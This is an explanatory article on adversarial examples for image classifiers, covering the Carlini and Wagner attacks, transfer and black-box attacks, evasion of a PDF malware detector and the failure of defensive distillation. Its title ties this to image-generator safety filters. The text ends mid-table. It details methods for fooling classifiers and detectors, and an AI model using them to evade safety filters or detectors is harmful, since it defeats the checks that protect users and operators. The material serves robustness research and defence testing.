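# Adversarial robustness of neural networks: the Carlini and Wagner attacks, adversarial training, and what they teach about safety filters in image generators

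## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to cause a mistake. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output.

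Two papers set the standards for the subject. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks that broke a defence that had seemed to stop almost every known attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks that kept much of their accuracy under attack. Similar questions now arise for text-to-image generators, whose operators try to block certain kinds of picture. Most of these generators use a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into an image step by step. A written prompt steers this process, so attackers mainly manipulate words, and the output is a picture rather than a label.

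### What a classifier computes

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel of a grey-scale picture and three (red, green and blue) for each pixel of a colour one. The network multiplies these numbers by its learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over many layers. At the end stands one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

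p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m))

Here z_i is the logit of class i and m is the number of classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

Training also requires a measure of how wrong an answer is. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. A training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is its slope with respect to each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

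An attacker can hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, that gradient shows whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Many standard attacks start from this gradient.

Three labelled image datasets recur throughout the literature. MNIST contains grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. ImageNet is a far larger set of photographs, which researchers usually sort into 1,000 classes.

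### The first adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network that classifies new photographs well can still misclassify a photograph almost identical to one it has just classified correctly. The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such inputs.

They set the search up as an optimisation problem. Take an image x and a wrong label l, and find the change r with the smallest Euclidean length for which the network assigns l to x + r. Every value of x + r must stay between 0 and 1, or the result is no longer an image. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a sum instead:

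c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the network grows more confident in the wrong label. The constant c balances the two terms, and they searched over its values for a small change that still produced l. They used L-BFGS, a standard routine for minimising smooth functions, in a box-constrained version that keeps values between 0 and 1.

The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. With changes that were hard to see, they made AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Their comparison with random noise on MNIST suggests that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the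 classifier still got about half of them right.

Security researchers had already developed a similar method. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, used gradient descent to lower a malware detector's score, with a cap on the total change. The detector counted keywords in PDF files. An attacker can easily add keywords to such a file but can hardly remove any without corrupting it, so the attack only added them. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Small neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, which left the attack no useful gradient to follow. Adding a term to the attack that drew each file towards typical harmless ones made evasion much easier.

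### Threat models and norms

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what counts as success.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the network should give, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label counts as success. Carlini and Wagner consider untargeted attacks strictly less powerful, since anyone who can run a targeted attack can try every wrong label and keep the result closest to the original input.

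Most work on images limits how much the attacker may change. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and is measured in a stated norm. A norm is a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers, and papers mainly use three.

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, however many others change too.

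The three norms can rank the same changes differently. Turning one black pixel white in a grey-scale picture is a change of size 1 in every norm. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 is a change of size 1,024 in L0 (every pixel), about 1.74 in L2 and 0.031 in L-infinity. An L0 budget therefore permits large changes to a few pixels, while an L-infinity budget permits small changes to all of them. Budgets are often written as fractions of 255 because digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

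### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in pockets of the input space so improbable that a test set never contains them, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost any image. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed the simpler explanation that networks are too linear.

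A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and decides by the sign of the total. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε does the most damage by changing every input by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, this shifts the total by ε·m·n. For the same ε and m, the shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

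Numbers make this plainer. Let a linear classifier have 3,072 inputs, as for CIFAR-10, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker changes each input by 8/255, or about 0.0314. Each input then contributes 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314 to the shift, which is next to nothing. All 3,072 together contribute about 0.96. No value has moved by more than about 3% of its range, and no single pixel looks different, but an image that scored +0.5 now scores −0.46 and lands in the other class. (The sum leaves out one complication: a value already at 0 or 1 can move only one way.)

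If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This is why random noise does so little harm, and why testing with it reveals almost nothing about robustness against an attacker.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that their designers build them from nearly linear parts, because such parts are easier to train. Close to a given image, then, one can treat the loss as if it were linear and let its gradient take the place of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

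x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. The attack computes one gradient, keeps only its signs, and moves each input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the method is exact. A model that misclassified 1.6% of unaltered threes and sevens misclassified 99% of the altered ones at ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a maxout network, a deep model, misclassified 89.4% of altered MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε allows each pixel to change by a quarter of its full range, which is large by later standards. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it is reasonable because MNIST pixels are practically either ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

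The one-step method rarely finds the smallest change that fools the network, and Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed for speed. Attacks that take many small steps do better. Projected gradient descent, the attack at the centre of Mądry's work, is one of them.

Linearity in high dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples, and the success of such a crude attack supports the linear explanation, but there may be other causes. Mądry and colleagues found successful changes that point partly against the gradient at the original image, which a purely linear explanation would not predict. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still see no consensus on the cause, and suggest that networks are fragile because they pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions.

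Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples geometrically. They sampled the inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class, and found that these spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural pictures of a class occupy roughly 20. If the inputs that the network labels "cat" fill nearly the whole space, every picture of a truck has one close by. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to features that predict the label well but break under small changes. These explanations may well be compatible, and researchers can measure robustness without choosing among them.

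### Access to the model, and transfer

The fast gradient sign method needs the network's weights. An attack with full access to the weights is called a white-box attack, and one without full access is called a black-box attack. Usage varies somewhat. In their survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) call an attack black-box even when the attacker knows something about the model's architecture or training procedure, as long as the weights remain hidden.

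Hiding a model's weights gives it limited protection, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST and found that slightly larger changes transferred much better. The smallest changes that fooled the first network raised the second's error only to 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size.

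Under the linear account, adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained for the same task may learn similar weights, so a direction that harms one would tend to harm the others. Goodfellow and colleagues found some support for this. When their maxout network and a plain linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, the two models gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

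An attacker can exploit transfer by training a substitute model, attacking it with white-box methods and sending the resulting examples to the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that this can work even between quite different kinds of model, including decision trees. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker saw only the labels that a remote service returned. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the attacker's examples, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%.

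Such success rates are hard to compare across papers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of works on transfer and found no standard way of evaluating the attacks. The choice of substitute alone affects the success rate. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), examples made on networks trained to resist attack transfer better than examples made on ordinary ones. When testing a defence, it is safer to assume a white-box attacker, as Carlini and Wagner do.

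### Accuracy under attack, and two kinds of bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly both unaltered and under every change within the budget. Robust accuracy can be zero even when clean accuracy is high. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports the following accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network without any defence under a strong set of attacks.

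| L-infinity budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none (clean) | 91.67% |
| 1/255 | 39.15% |
| 2/255 | 6.46% |
| 4/255 | 0.04% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% |

A robust accuracy figure can therefore only be interpreted alongside its budget and norm. It also depends on the attack used, because nobody can try every change within the budget. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. If 50 of 100 images are still classified correctly, the true robust accuracy on those images is at most 50%. It may be far lower, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make that bound much too high.

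A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, and robustness proved this way is called certified robustness. If someone proves for 30 of the 100 images that no change within the budget makes the network misclassify the image, robust accuracy is at least 30%, whatever attacks people invent later. Carlini and Wagner note that proofs are much harder to obtain in practice than attacks.

Szegedy and colleagues had already sketched one route to such a proof. For each layer of AlexNet, they computed an upper bound on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. Small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial example exists nearby. The eight bounds they published multiply to roughly 790,000, which is far too loose to guarantee anything useful. However, large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist.

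### What a norm leaves out

All of these figures rest on the assumption that people would overlook a change with a small norm or think it irrelevant, but norms match human perception only approximately. As Carlini and Wagner write, "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity."

Pixel norms don't reliably measure how different two images look to a person. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation of a photograph is barely noticeable to a person but counts as a large change because it alters many pixel values. Conversely, a change with a small norm can remove an edge that matters to the viewer. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of those because earlier papers had done so.

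Changes at the common budget of 8/255 are small but not always invisible, and how often people notice them varies between studies. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* reports that 330 people, after seeing an example of what to look for, spotted changes of this size in bird photographs more than 80% of the time. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered faces side by side. They picked out the altered face 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and did no better than chance at 4/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers flagged only 27.4% of the images altered at 8/255. The three studies used different pictures, attacks and questions, which probably explains much of the variation.

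More elaborate image measures have not solved the problem. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for collecting human judgements of adversarial images, compared people's ratings with several automatic measures, and even the best rarely reached a correlation of 0.3.

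## The Carlini and Wagner attacks

Carlini and Wagner built one attack for each of the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. They intended the attacks to test defences, beginning with defensive distillation, a training method that had stopped almost all earlier attacks.

All three are targeted white-box attacks. They are also minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that produces the chosen label. The fast gradient sign method is a fixed-budget attack, which tries to increase the network's loss as much as possible within a given limit ε. A minimum-norm attack solves a harder problem, but its results are more informative because it returns a distance for each image. Together, these distances give an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget. For example, if an attack needs changes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 to fool a network on four images, robust accuracy on them is at most 50%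 at a budget of 0.5 and at most 25% at 0.8.

The L2 attack comes first here, because the L0 attack runs it over and over and the L-infinity attack borrows most of its parts.

### From a constraint to a penalty

Let x be the original image, δ (delta) the change, and t the target class, which is the wrong label the attacker wants. The attacker has to find the smallest δ that meets two conditions:

- the network assigns the label t to x + δ;
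- every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The first condition is the difficult one. A label stays constant over a whole region and then jumps at the boundary, so it has no slope for an optimiser to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function f that is zero or negative when the network assigns t, and positive otherwise. They then add f to the squared distance as a penalty:

minimise |δ|² + c·f(x + δ)

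The constant c weights the penalty. Szegedy and colleagues had minimised a similar sum, but their penalty was the cross-entropy loss and their constant multiplied the distance.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect of c. Suppose the target class trails the leading class by 3 logits and gains 2 logits on it for every unit of distance d. The sum is then d² + c·(3 − 2d) until the target class draws level at d = 1.5, and d² after that. With c = 1, the sum is smallest at d = 1, where the target still trails by 1 logit, so the attack fails. With c = 2, the sum keeps falling until d = 1.5, so the attack succeeds with the smallest possible change.

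Here any c above 1.5 gives the same answer, but on real networks a very large c can give a worse one. The first steps of the search then follow whichever direction lowers f fastest and practically ignore the distance, so the search can end at an adversarial example much further away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than it needed.

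Carlini and Wagner therefore use a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works. The search raises c after a failure and lowers it after a success. Choosing c this way gave a distance within 5% of the best distance for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

### Seven candidate penalties

Carlini and Wagner compared seven of the many functions that could serve as f. Some of the seven use the network's probabilities, and others use its logits. They ran the comparison on 1,000 random MNIST cases, with 20 rounds of binary search over c and 10,000 optimisation steps for each value of c.

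The table gives the results for a randomly chosen target class. The last column shows the mean L2 distance for each penalty divided by the mean for f6, the penalty Carlini and Wagner adopted. The means include only successful attacks.

| Penalty | What it measures | Success rate | Distance relative to f6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy loss for the target class, shifted by a constant | 100% | 1.25 |
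| f2 | gap between the highest other probability and the target's, never below zero | 44% | 0.93 |
| f3 | a smoothed version of f2 | 44% | 1.00 |
| f4 | how far the target's probability falls short of 0.5 | 55% | 1.16 |
| f5 | a logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 1.03 |
| f6 | gap between the highest other logit and the target's, never below zero | 100% | 1.00 |
| f7 | a smoothed version of f6 | 100% | 1.02 |

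The low distance for f2 is misleading because it leaves out the 56% of cases in which the attack failed, which were probably the harder ones. The clearest contrast is between f2 and f6. Both measure how far the target class scores below the highest-scoring other class, but f2 compares probabilities, after the softmax, while f6 compares logits, before it. Switching to logits raised the success rate from 44% to 100%.

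Carlini and Wagner explain this by the shape of the softmax. They moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial example and found that the target class's logit changes almost linearly along the way. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and steep near the boundary. With two classes, the slope of the target's probability p with respect to its logit is p·(1 − p). When the target's logit is 14 below the other class's, the slope is about 0.0000008. It rises to about 0.0009 when the gap is 7 and to 0.25 when the logits are equal.

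No single c works along the whole of such a curve. At the start, c must exceed the inverse of the penalty's gradient, or the distance term will keep the search at the original image. As the search moves away, the gradient grows steeply, and the same c makes the penalty overwhelm the distance term. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The smaller gradient requires a c of about a million, which matches the average c that their search settled on for f4.

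Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objective functions, but in their own results it always succeeded, at distances 25% to 29% larger than f6's, while f2, f3 and f4 often failed. They attribute its weakness to a gradient that is tiny near the original image and then grows steeply, which is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of cross-entropy. For logits of 8, 5 and 1 with the second class as the target, the loss is 3.05, almost the same as the gap of 3 between the top two logits, and its slope with respect to the target's logit is −0.95, which is far from tiny.

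The formulas printed for f1 and f5 contain errors, so they do not settle the question. As printed, f1 falls as the cross-entropy rises, which would drive the search away from the target, and f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The case for using logits rather than probabilities is strong, but the reason for cross-entropy's extra 25% remains unclear.

### Keeping the pixels valid

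The second condition, that every value stays between 0 and 1, is called a box constraint. The version of L-BFGS that Szegedy and colleagues used handles it directly, but many other optimisers do not. Carlini and Wagner tested three ways to enforce the constraint with such optimisers.

Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then resets any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. This can interfere with optimisers that use momentum, because the reset changes the image without updating the momentum.

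Clipped gradient descent applies the limits only inside f, so the pixel values themselves can leave the allowed range. If a value drifts to 1.4, f treats it as 1. Moving it from 1.4 to 1.3 doesn't change f, so the gradient of f for that pixel is zero and the search may never bring the value back, even where a lower value would help.

The third method is a change of variables. The attack introduces a new number w for each pixel value and sets

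x_i + δ_i = ½·(tanh(w_i) + 1)

The function tanh is S-shaped and always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. For example, w values of −2, 0 and 2 give pixel values of about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. The optimiser can move w anywhere without producing an invalid image, and the curve has no completely flat stretch where the optimiser could get stuck.

Carlini and Wagner chose the tanh substitution, although their results gave little reason to prefer it to projection. With f6 and an average target, projection gave distances about 2% smaller than tanh did, and clipping gave distances about 18% larger. The choice of penalty mattered far more than the choice between projection and tanh.

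Carlini and Wagner searched for adversarial examples with Adam, an optimiser that uses momentum and adapts the step size for each coordinate. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good examples but took much longer.

The search treats pixel values as continuous, but a stored image allows only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Earlier work could mostly ignore this, because a change of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 25 of these steps, and rounding barely affects it. The new attacks sometimes change a pixel by only one or two steps, so rounding can undo them. Carlini and Wagner round every value to the nearest whole number and, if that weakens the attack, repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. The repair never failed, and all their success rates are for images after rounding.

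### The final objective and its confidence setting

With these parts in place, the L2 attack searches for the w that minimises

|½·(tanh(w) + 1) − x|² + c·f(½·(tanh(w) + 1))

where f is a slightly modified f6. Writing x' for the altered image and Z_i for the logit of class i on that image, it is

f(x') = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i − Z_t, −κ )

The inner part is the highest non-target logit minus the target's logit. It is positive when another class has a higher logit than the target and negative when the target's logit is the highest. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this penalty the margin loss and treats it as the only real difference from the formulation of Szegedy and colleagues.

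The constant κ (kappa) sets how far the target must lead before the penalty stops rewarding further progress. Take three classes with the second as the target:

- Logits of 8, 5 and 1 give f = 8 − 5 = 3. The target trails by 3.
- Logits of 6, 6.5 and 1 give a difference of 6 − 6.5 = −0.5. With κ = 0, f is 0, and the search has no reason to go further. With κ = 1, f is −0.5, and it can still fall to −1, so the search continues until the target leads by a full logit.

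Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they want the smallest change. A larger κ requires a larger change, but the network then misclassifies the adversarial example with more confidence.

Adversarial examples made with a higher κ transfer better to other networks. An example made with κ = 0 only just crosses the first network's boundary, so a second network with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly. To measure the effect, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one, and tested the resulting examples on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20.

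Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum, where every small step makes the result worse even though a better solution exists farther away. The attack therefore restarts from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from the original image to the closest adversarial example found so far.

### The L0 attack

The L0 norm counts altered pixels. If a pixel has already changed, moving it a little further leaves the count as it was, so the gradient of the norm is zero almost everywhere and plain gradient descent has nothing to follow. The attack works by elimination instead:

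1. Run the L2 attack on an allowed set of pixels, which at first contains the whole image.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of f at the adversarial example. The product estimates how much that pixel's change contributes to the attack.
3. Return the pixel that contributes least to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack no longer finds an adversarial example, and keep the last one that worked.

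The gradient in the second step matters because it affects which pixel the attack freezes. A pixel that has changed by 0.5 where the gradient has size 0.1 contributes about 0.05, while one that has changed by 0.1 where the gradient has size 2 contributes about 0.2. The attack freezes the first, even though it has changed more. When Carlini and Wagner ignored the gradient and froze the pixel with the smallest change, the final count of altered pixels was 1.5 times higher.

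The attack ends with a set of pixels that it cannot reduce further, though a different, smaller set may exist. To save time, each round starts from the previous round's solution, since freezing one more pixel seldom changes the solution much. The constant c starts at about 0.0001 and doubles whenever the L2 attack fails.

The standard L0 attack until then was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues had introduced. It works in the opposite direction, starting with no altered pixels. At each step it uses the gradients of the logits to find the pair of pixels that would most raise the target class while lowering the others, and changes both. It stops when the label changes or when it has altered too many pixels. Because it never undoes a change, an early mistake stays in the final image. Searching all pairs also takes a lot of computation. An ImageNet picture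 for the network that Carlini and Wagner attacked has 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, which makes about 70 billion pairs to consider at every step.

### The L-infinity attack

The L-infinity norm poses a different problem, because it depends only on the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The norm is 0.50, and its gradient pushes only the first pixel back. The second can still grow, so after the next step the first change may be 0.49 and the second 0.50. The search can keep alternating like this without ever reducing both.

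Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ (tau):

c·f(x + δ) + the sum over all i of max(|δ_i| − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.45, changes of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 incur penalties of 0.05, 0.04 and 0. The search now reduces both large changes together and leaves the small one alone. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the search finds a solution with all changes below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and searches again from that solution. It stops when the search finds no such solution. To reduce the largest change to 0.013, a typical result on CIFAR-10, the attack must lower the threshold about 41 times.

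### How the attacks compared with earlier ones

Carlini and Wagner ran the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet images that a pre-trained Inception v3 network classified correctly. They chose the target class in three ways. In the average case, it was a random wrong label. In the best case, they tried every wrong label as the target and kept the easiest, and in the worst case they kept the hardest. ImageNet has too many classes to try them all, so they sampled 100 targets for each ImageNet image.

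Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with JSMA in the L0 norm and DeepFool in the L2 norm. DeepFool, an attack from 2015, treats the network as linear. It computes the shortest step across the nearest boundary of that simplified network, takes a step in that direction on the real network, and repeats until the label changes. It cannot aim for a particular label, so it can be compared fairly only with their best-case results. In the L-infinity norm, the strongest attack they compared against was iterative gradient sign, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps within a fixed budget.

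The new attacks succeeded on every image, for every kind of target, on all three datasets. The mean distances were as follows.

| Norm and target | Dataset | Carlini and Wagner | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, average case | MNIST | 16 pixels | 45 pixels (JSMA) |
| L0, average case | CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels | 58 pixels (JSMA) |
| L0, average case | ImageNet | 410 pixels | no success |
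| L2, easiest label | MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 (DeepFool) |
| L2, easiest label | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 (DeepFool) |
| L2, easiest label | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 (DeepFool) |
| L-infinity, average case | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.19 (iterative gradient sign) |
| L-infinity, average case | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.014 (iterative gradient sign) |
| L-infinity, average case | ImageNet | 0.006 | 0.01 (iterative gradient sign) |

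The gains in L0 are large. The 410 pixels changed on ImageNet make up less than half a per cent of the picture, compared with about 2% for the 16 pixels on MNIST. In L2, the gain ranges from a factor of about 1.6 on MNIST to 5 on CIFAR-10. The network misclassified 20% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images. In the best case these need no change, so they count as zeros and lower the average.

Under the L-infinity norm, Carlini and Wagner's attack improves only slightly on earlier ones on the two smaller datasets. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign needed a smaller change than their attack, 0.0078 against 0.0092. This is an exception to their statement that their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier ones for every norm and dataset. Their attack did clearly better than the one-step fast gradient sign method, which reached an average target on 51% of CIFAR-10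 images and 2% of ImageNet images.

Carlini and Wagner also write that on ImageNet they can obtain any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of 1/255, or about 0.004. Their averages support this for the easiest label, where the mean change was 0.004. The mean was 0.006 for a random label and 0.01 for the least likely one, changes that are still tiny but larger than flipping the lowest bit can produce.

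A smaller experiment altered a completely black image so that the network would classify it as each of the ten digits in turn. When Papernot and colleagues had done this with JSMA, the images for 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly resembled those digits. The stronger Carlini and Wagner attacks produced no recognisable digits. The earlier resemblance came from the larger changes that JSMA needed, and was not evidence that the network had learnt what a digit looks like.

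### Running cost and faster successors

Carlini and Wagner give no exact timings for their attacks, because they had optimised only some of the attacks they compared for graphics processors. They estimate that their L2 and L-infinity attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. Their L0 attack is 2 to 10 times slower than their own optimised version of JSMA. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for an attacker with a single picture but harder to manage for someone who wants to test a defence on thousands of images or generate new adversarial examples throughout training.

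The search over c accounts for most of the computation. The comparison of the seven penalties tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. Much of this was a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps in 92% of cases. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack code, suggests fixing c in advance to save time. This loses some of the precision that the search provides.

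Later minimum-norm attacks avoid the search. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) describes FMN, which looks for the most confident misclassification within a budget ε while adjusting ε to bring the image as close to the boundary as possible. The budget replaces c and adapts during a single run. FMN works in the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, and also in L1, the sum of the absolute changes. Pintor reports smaller changes and faster convergence than existing attacks in every norm except L2, where FMN only matched the best of them.

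In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested such claims under the same conditions. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each 2,000 passes through the network per image, enough for about 1,000 gradient steps. They compared the distances each attack found with the smallest found by any of them. A score of 100% means an attack always matched the smallest known distance.

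The σ-zero attack ranked first in L0, with an average of 98.4% on CIFAR-10, and DDN (decoupled direction and norm) ranked first in L2. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that step length doesn't depend on how steep the loss is, and the top-ranked ones vary the step length as they go. Only a few of the leading attacks use Adam or momentum.

The Carlini and Wagner L2 attack still did well under this budget, although its search over c and its gradient steps both had to fit within the 2,000 passes. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, its three best implementations scored between 95.5% and 96%, against 98% for DDN and 98.9% for ALMA, another later attack. Two other implementations scored only 84.8% and 65.3%.

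The same five implementations varied even more on a network trained to resist attack, from 44.8% to 95.2%. Anyone who reports that a defence withstood "the Carlini and Wagner attack" should therefore specify the implementation and settings. The L-infinity version of the attack averaged 62.5% on CIFAR-10, one of the five lowest scores in that norm.

More recent evaluations leave the original attacks out. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled seven minimum-norm methods, none by Carlini and Wagner, and searched for the combinations that find the smallest changes for a given amount of computation. Each run was limited to 1,000 passes. For L0, the combinations rely mainly on σ-zero. For L2, they use ALMA, PDGD and a minimum-norm version of projected gradient descent. DDN was also available for L2, but the search gave it none of the computation. A method that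 ranks first on its own may add little to a group if the others already find the same adversarial examples.

The margin objective, a difference of logits, has lasted better than the search method built around it. Mądry and colleagues used this objective with projected gradient descent to test their own networks. Cinà and colleagues write that most current attacks rely on three losses: cross-entropy, the difference of logits, and a rescaled version of that difference.

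## How defensive distillation failed

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence with unusually good published results. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) that it cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45% with almost no loss of accuracy. The adversarial examples still existed, but the attacks of the time needed the network's gradients to find them, and the defence had made those gradients too small for the computer to store.

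### Training one network on another's answers

Distillation began as a way to compress networks, by training a small network to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the procedure for defence instead. It relies on a softmax with an extra constant T, the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_m/T))

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. For fixed logits, a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Logits of 10, 4 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0001 at T = 1, but 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at T = 100.

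The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at T, and keep its probabilities as new "soft" labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

A soft label carries more information than an ordinary one. The soft label for a badly written 7 might assign a probability of 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", whereas the ordinary label pushes the network towards complete confidence in "7". Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to produce a smoother network, whose output changes little when the input changes slightly.

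To support this, they calculated that, for fixed logits, the slope of each probability with respect to each pixel contains the factor 1/T, so a high temperature should make the network less sensitive. The fourth step removes that factor, but they conjectured that training had already built the lower sensitivity into the weights. They left a formal analysis to future work.

### The reported results

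Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with JSMA, the attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, and let it alter at most 112 input values. They took 100 images from each dataset and tried all nine wrong labels for each image. These are some of the success rates.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| no distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
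| distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

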